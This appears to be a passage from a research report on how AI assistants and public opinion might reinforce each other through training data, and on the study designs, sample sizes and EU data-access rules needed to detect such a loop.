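An effect that faded while people kept using AI normally would damage the case for the loop. A fade after a single conversation is weaker evidence, because regular use could renew the effect. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) provides this weaker evidence, since the changes it found after one interaction did not last. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues is closer to the right test. Their seven weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none differed clearly from zero, though the policy they tested seldom came up.

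Researchers can test the return link using changes in public opinion that AI did not cause, since models that absorb public opinion should absorb those changes too. The recent fall in the share of Americans who want less immigration is a good test case. Researchers could ask the same questions about immigration policy of models whose training text ended before the fall and models whose training text ended well after it. The questions should be about the policy rather than the polls, because a model's answers can accurately describe the shift in opinion even if its own slant hasn't changed.

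If the later models' answers had not changed at all, that would be strong evidence against the data path, at least for that subject. A change would be harder to interpret, because the developers may have changed the tuning, or the models may have learned about the same events that changed the public's mind.

The third kind of evidence is diversity of views. Qiu and colleagues treat a loss of diversity as the observable sign of lock-in, so if views stayed varied as heavy use spread, that would count against lock-in by a shared model. Their WildChat results on this are mixed. A loss of diversity would be weaker evidence for the loop, since one-way influence could also cause it. Steady diversity would not rule out a separate risk that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, in which assistants with long memories adapt to each user and harden whatever that user already believes. A population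 could then stay as divided as ever while its members became harder to persuade.

### Reinforcing spirals

Researchers have studied a similar loop since 2007, when the communication scholar Michael Slater proposed that people's media use changes their attitudes, which then change the media they use. *How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics* (Thomas, Shehata and colleagues, 2021) sets out the three patterns Slater expected from these "reinforcing spirals".

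In a positive feedback loop, media use and attitudes increase each other. In maintenance, they reinforce each other but stay steady, perhaps because the person already watches and believes about as much as they ever will. In homeostasis, the effects are weak, and small fluctuations soon disappear. Slater thought that positive feedback happened only for limited periods, when an event or a prominent issue triggered it, and that mutual reinforcement would be stronger among people who identified closely with a group that felt threatened. An average over several quiet years could therefore miss a loop that was strong for three months before a referendum.

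Thomas and colleagues also explain an error that would be easy to make when studying AI. Suppose a survey finds that people who use chatbots a lot are more in favour of a school tax. They may have favoured it before they ever saw a chatbot. The survey compares different people, whereas the theory is about whether a person who uses a chatbot more than they usually do later becomes more favourable than they usually are. The first pattern can appear without the second. In one study of adolescents that Thomas and colleagues describe, those who did more media multitasking had more attention problems, but a rise in a particular adolescent's multitasking didn't lead to more attention problems later, nor did a rise in attention problems lead to more multitasking.

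Thomas and colleagues ran six statistical models commonly used for panel data on the same survey of adolescents. The results varied by model, and in simulations some of the models could lead to wrong conclusions. They recommend models that explicitly separate changes within a person from differences between people. Without that separation, researchers running a panel study of chatbot users could mistake a difference in who uses chatbots for a spiral.

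Slater's loop also operates within a single viewer, who changes what they watch even if the television channel stays the same. In the AI loop, the model itself changes for everyone who uses it, including people whose opinions never changed.

### What channel numbers revealed about Fox News

The best estimates of both halves of a media loop come from cable television. People who watch Fox News vote Republican more often, but this could be because Fox persuades them or because Republicans like Fox. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used channel numbers to separate the two explanations. Fox joined local cable systems in the late 1990s, when they were adding many channels at once, and new channels often took the next free number. So Fox might be channel 25 in one town and 65 in another, for reasons unrelated to politics. Viewers tend to start from the popular low-numbered channels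 and stop at something nearby, so a lower number brought Fox more viewers.

A typical difference in position (one standard deviation) changed viewing time by about 2.5 minutes a week. Among people who watched more for this reason, the extra minutes raised the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by about 0.3 percentage points.

The method fails if cable companies gave Fox better channel numbers in conservative places. Martin and Yurukoglu found no sign of this in the 1996 election results or in local demographics. They also checked satellite subscribers in the same postal areas, who saw a national line-up instead of the local one. Fox's local cable number didn't predict how much Fox these subscribers watched. When the comparison is only between places in the same county, the estimate stays about the same size, but its margin of error includes zero.

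With persuasion estimated separately, they could use the ordinary correlation between watching and voting to work out how much viewers preferred news close to their own views. Someone whose politics matched Fox's in 2008 was about 45% more likely to watch Fox than to watch its liberal rival MSNBC. They then put both forces into one model, in which a viewer's ideology changes each year like this:

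new ideology = (old ideology + ρ × hours × channel's ideology) / (1 + ρ × hours).

Here "hours" means hours of viewing per week. The estimate of ρ was about 0.052, so watching an hour a week for a year moves a viewer about 5% of the way towards the channel. That makes the channel more attractive to the viewer, who watches a little more the next year.

Martin and Yurukoglu simulated ten years of this loop with 10,000 viewers. The distribution of opinion developed two peaks, and a standard measure of polarization rose by about 2.5%. American surveys showed a rise of roughly the same size over a decade, although that trend was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When they removed the taste for like-minded news from the simulation, polarization barely rose, but the whole population drifted to the right because left-leaning viewers now watched Fox too.

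That comparison doesn't isolate the loop, because removing the taste also removes the sorting that existed on the first day, before anybody had been persuaded. To measure the feedback alone, one would hold each viewer's initial choice of channels fixed. The model also implies that Fox added 0.46 points to the Republican vote in 2000 and 6.34 points in 2008, but these larger estimates need caution because they extend an effect measured on a few minutes of viewing to the channel's whole audience.

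The cable study also lacks the return link that matters for AI, from the audience back to the medium. In the ten-year simulation, every channel keeps its 2008 slant however its viewers change. The real channels did change, but not in an obvious response to demand. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox would have had more viewers if it had been considerably more centrist. Ratings aren't the same as profits, so this doesn't prove that Fox's owners gave up money for politics. A medium that learns from its audience may still change in ways that its audience didn't cause.

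An AI version of the study would need something as arbitrary as a channel number to influence which assistant people use. The default assistant on a phone might work, if buyers choose the phone for its camera or price. The study would also need a comparison group like the satellite subscribers, such as people nearby whose phones come with a different assistant, and a dated record of each assistant's slant. This design would identify only the influence link. To test the return link, researchers would need something that changed opinion in one place without directly affecting the AI, so they could see whether the AI's slant then shifted in the same direction.

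### Why randomising individuals misses the loop

Most of the experiments in the earlier sections assigned individuals at random, which is the right way to measure influence on individuals. That design can't measure a feedback loop that runs through the whole population, because the treatment and control groups both get the same updated model.

Suppose a slant has a direct effect of 2 points, the loop gain is 0.2, and a random half of all users get the slanted model. Average opinion rises by 1 point at first. The next update reflects this rise and moves everyone, including the control group, by another 0.2 points. Later updates bring the loop's total effect to 0.25 points in each group. The slanted group is then up by 2.25 points and the control group by 0.25, so the measured difference is 2. If everyone got the slanted model, opinion would rise by 2.5 points.

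A trial with 3,000 participants contributes almost nothing to the training text of a model with hundreds of millions of users. Velez and colleagues didn't retrain the assistant on what participants wrote, so their trial didn't include the step where people's writing feeds back into the model.

### Designs that could find it

Researchers could randomly assign whole towns instead of individual people. This would work well for Wihbey's imagined news outlet, because the whole loop stays inside the town, but badly for a global chatbot, because every town's posts end up in the same training text.

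Researchers studying a single national system can randomise weeks instead of places. In an experiment published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. The articles increased national Twitter discussion of those subjects by about 63% of a normal day's volume. A company could likewise switch an AI feature on and off in randomly chosen weeks. This might detect a loop that operates within days through live search, but it couldn't detect one that runs through training, because that loop takes months and doesn't reverse when the feature is switched off.

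**Staggered launches** allow researchers to compare places that have a service with places that don't have it yet. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used the spread of Fox News in this way in 2007, but the method depends on accurate records of where a service is available. Martin and Yurukoglu later found that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group already had Fox on cable in 2000. AI features allow similar comparisons. Google brought AI Overviews to the United States in May 2024, to Britain that August and to Germany in March 2025. But three countries are a tiny sample, and each had an election or a change of government during the rollout.

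ChatGPT launched almost everywhere at once, so the only available comparison is between before and after. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) makes that comparison for political discussion on an online platform and finds that content became more polarized after the launch. Because ChatGPT appeared three weeks after the 2022 midterms, the researchers repeated the analysis with false launch dates to check that ordinary politics didn't explain the result. They note that they measured what people posted, not what they believed. Evidence about posts may be enough for the data path, since models train on posts.

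**Bans and outages.** Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing new software fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Searches for software to bypass such blocks rose at the same time. Political opinions are unlikely to have changed in two days, and the study didn't measure them.

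Bans on news sources have similar limits. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) found that the slant of posts by people who had engaged with Russia Today and Sputnik changed after the two Russian outlets were banned, but the change was no longer statistically significant from the sixth day. When Meta blocked news in Canada in August 2023, engagement with the Facebook pages of national outlets fell by about 64% and of local ones by about 85%, according to *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025). Users then posted screenshots of articles, which drew about as much engagement as the links had. People would probably find similar ways around a ban on a popular chatbot. Such a ban would also prevent only new exposure, and the X experiment suggests that switching a system off doesn't undo its earlier effects.

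A group that gave up chatbots for two years would be a valuable but imperfect source of independent opinion. In a shorter experiment with Facebook, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterms. The participants ended up knowing less about the news, but their views on policy were less polarized. People in a chatbot experiment would still read posts that AI had edited and talk to friends who used it, and people who can give up chatbots for two years are unusual.

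Researchers may find it easier to give people access to AI than to take it away. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools to get past internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had little effect, because few students went looking for uncensored news. When the researchers also encouraged students to read it for a while, the students' beliefs changed. An AI trial that only hands out subscriptions might show no effect for the same reason.

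The most direct test of the data path would be to train one copy of a model on recent text, and another on the same text with recent posts about a few chosen issues replaced by posts from before chatbots. If both models answered questions on those issues alike, recent opinion wasn't affecting their answers. If they differed, researchers could give each model to a random group of people and measure how much the difference affected their views.

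Two training runs on identical text can differ by chance, so each version would need to be trained several times. Older posts lack recent facts as well as recent opinions, and separating the two would take careful selection. Waight and colleagues' extra training on Chinese state media is the nearest published experiment, though it used propaganda.

Researchers can ask AI models and a panel of people the same questions every month and see whose answers change first. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) already did this for models, questioning 12 of them almost daily from July to November 2024. With a matching panel of voters, such a record could show whether models followed opinion, opinion followed models, or both followed the news. The main difficulty is that both may have followed the news. This is less of a problem for issues on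 which opinion moved in one country but not in others that use the same model.

### How small an effect anyone could find

With a direct effect of 2 points and a gain of 0.2, the total is 2/(1 − 0.2), or 2.5 points, of which the loop contributes 0.5. To find that half point, researchers would have to compare people who use a slanted AI that learns from the public with people who use an equally slanted AI that doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is about

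n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is the share of people who support the tax and d is the difference to be detected, both as proportions. The 7.85 comes from the conventional standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Near an even split, p is 0.5, and a difference of half a percentage point makes d 0.005, so each group needs about 157,000 people.

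| Loop gain | Total effect (points) | Added by the loop (points) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 795,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 157,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 9,800 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 600 |

A strong loop would therefore be fairly easy to detect if anyone ran the right comparison for long enough. The loop's contribution builds up over several updates. With a gain of 0.8, it would be only 1.6 points after one update, and a study that stopped there would need about 15,000 people per group. A weak loop would be almost impossible to detect. A study of realistic size that found no effect would rule out a gain of 0.8 but provide very little evidence about a gain of 0.2.

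These figures also assume that people respond independently, which they wouldn't if researchers assigned whole towns. People in the same town resemble one another, so each extra resident adds less information. If researchers survey 500 people per town and 1% of the variation in opinion lies between towns, each group needs about 6 times as many people (1 + 499 × 0.01), or some 940,000 in nearly 1,900 towns.

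Surveying the same people before and after reduces the number of participants needed. Velez and colleagues' estimate for support of a basic income had a standard error of 1.36 points with 2,566 people, so they could reliably detect an effect of about 3.8 points. At the same precision per person, detecting a half-point effect would take roughly 150,000 people in total, about half of what the formula gives. The reduction probably comes from accounting for participants' earlier answers.

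Estimating the gain from its two parts may be more practical. If a 1-point change in public opinion moves a model's answers by 0.5 points, and a 1-point change in the answers moves opinion by 0.4 points, the gain is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Measuring the first effect requires no survey participants, and a researcher can collect a million model answers cheaply. However, this method assumes that the two estimates can be combined. An estimate of influence from paid volunteers talking about tax may not apply to the public, and any error in one estimate is multiplied by the other.

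### Who holds the data

AI companies have most of what these designs require: the conversations, the ratings, the training text and the dates of every model change, including unannounced ones. Social media companies know what each user saw, and polling organisations have the panels that could measure opinion over years, but no single body has all three.

Companies publish some totals. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, and Velez and colleagues quote the results. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Figures like these help researchers estimate exposure, but outsiders can't link them to what the same users believed a month later.

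The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers their strongest legal claim to data from platforms. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. These companies must let qualifying researchers study data already public on their services. Since 29 October 2025, researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can also request internal data, such as records of what a ranking system showed to whom. These vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

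The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, and the Act counts harm to civic discourse and elections among them, so a study of the loop should qualify. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Companies have also been slow to meet the easier requirement of giving researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. Even full compliance wouldn't be enough for most of the designs above, because they need a company to run an experiment and the Act only gives researchers a right to see data.

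The Act covers chatbots unevenly. AI features inside a designated service, such as AI Overviews in Google Search or Grok on X, plausibly fall under the same duties as the service. A separate chatbot has those duties only once the Commission designates it, however many people use it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began to consider designating it. If the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, researchers and the company might well disagree about whether the duties cover conversations that involve no search.

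The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main web domains they collected text from and whether they trained on users' conversations. A researcher could use this to learn whether a return path exists, but not how much political opinion it carries. The Commission can demand more information and evaluate a model, with or without outside experts, but independent researchers have no similar right to the training text.

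Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU law may be insufficient for AI that shapes opinion on this scale. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue more broadly that AI regulation deals mostly with harm to individuals and with particular uses, and offers few tools for assessing the combined effect of many harmless-looking answers.

Researchers can do some of this work without a company's permission. Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, and the researchers who reordered feeds on X used browser extensions. EU residents can also ask a company for a copy of their personal data, including their chats, and pass it on to researchers. If a few thousand volunteers did this and answered the same survey every few months, researchers could separate changes within a person from differences between people. The volunteers would be more interested in the subject than most users, and researchers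 couldn't tell from the chats what the next model had learned from them.
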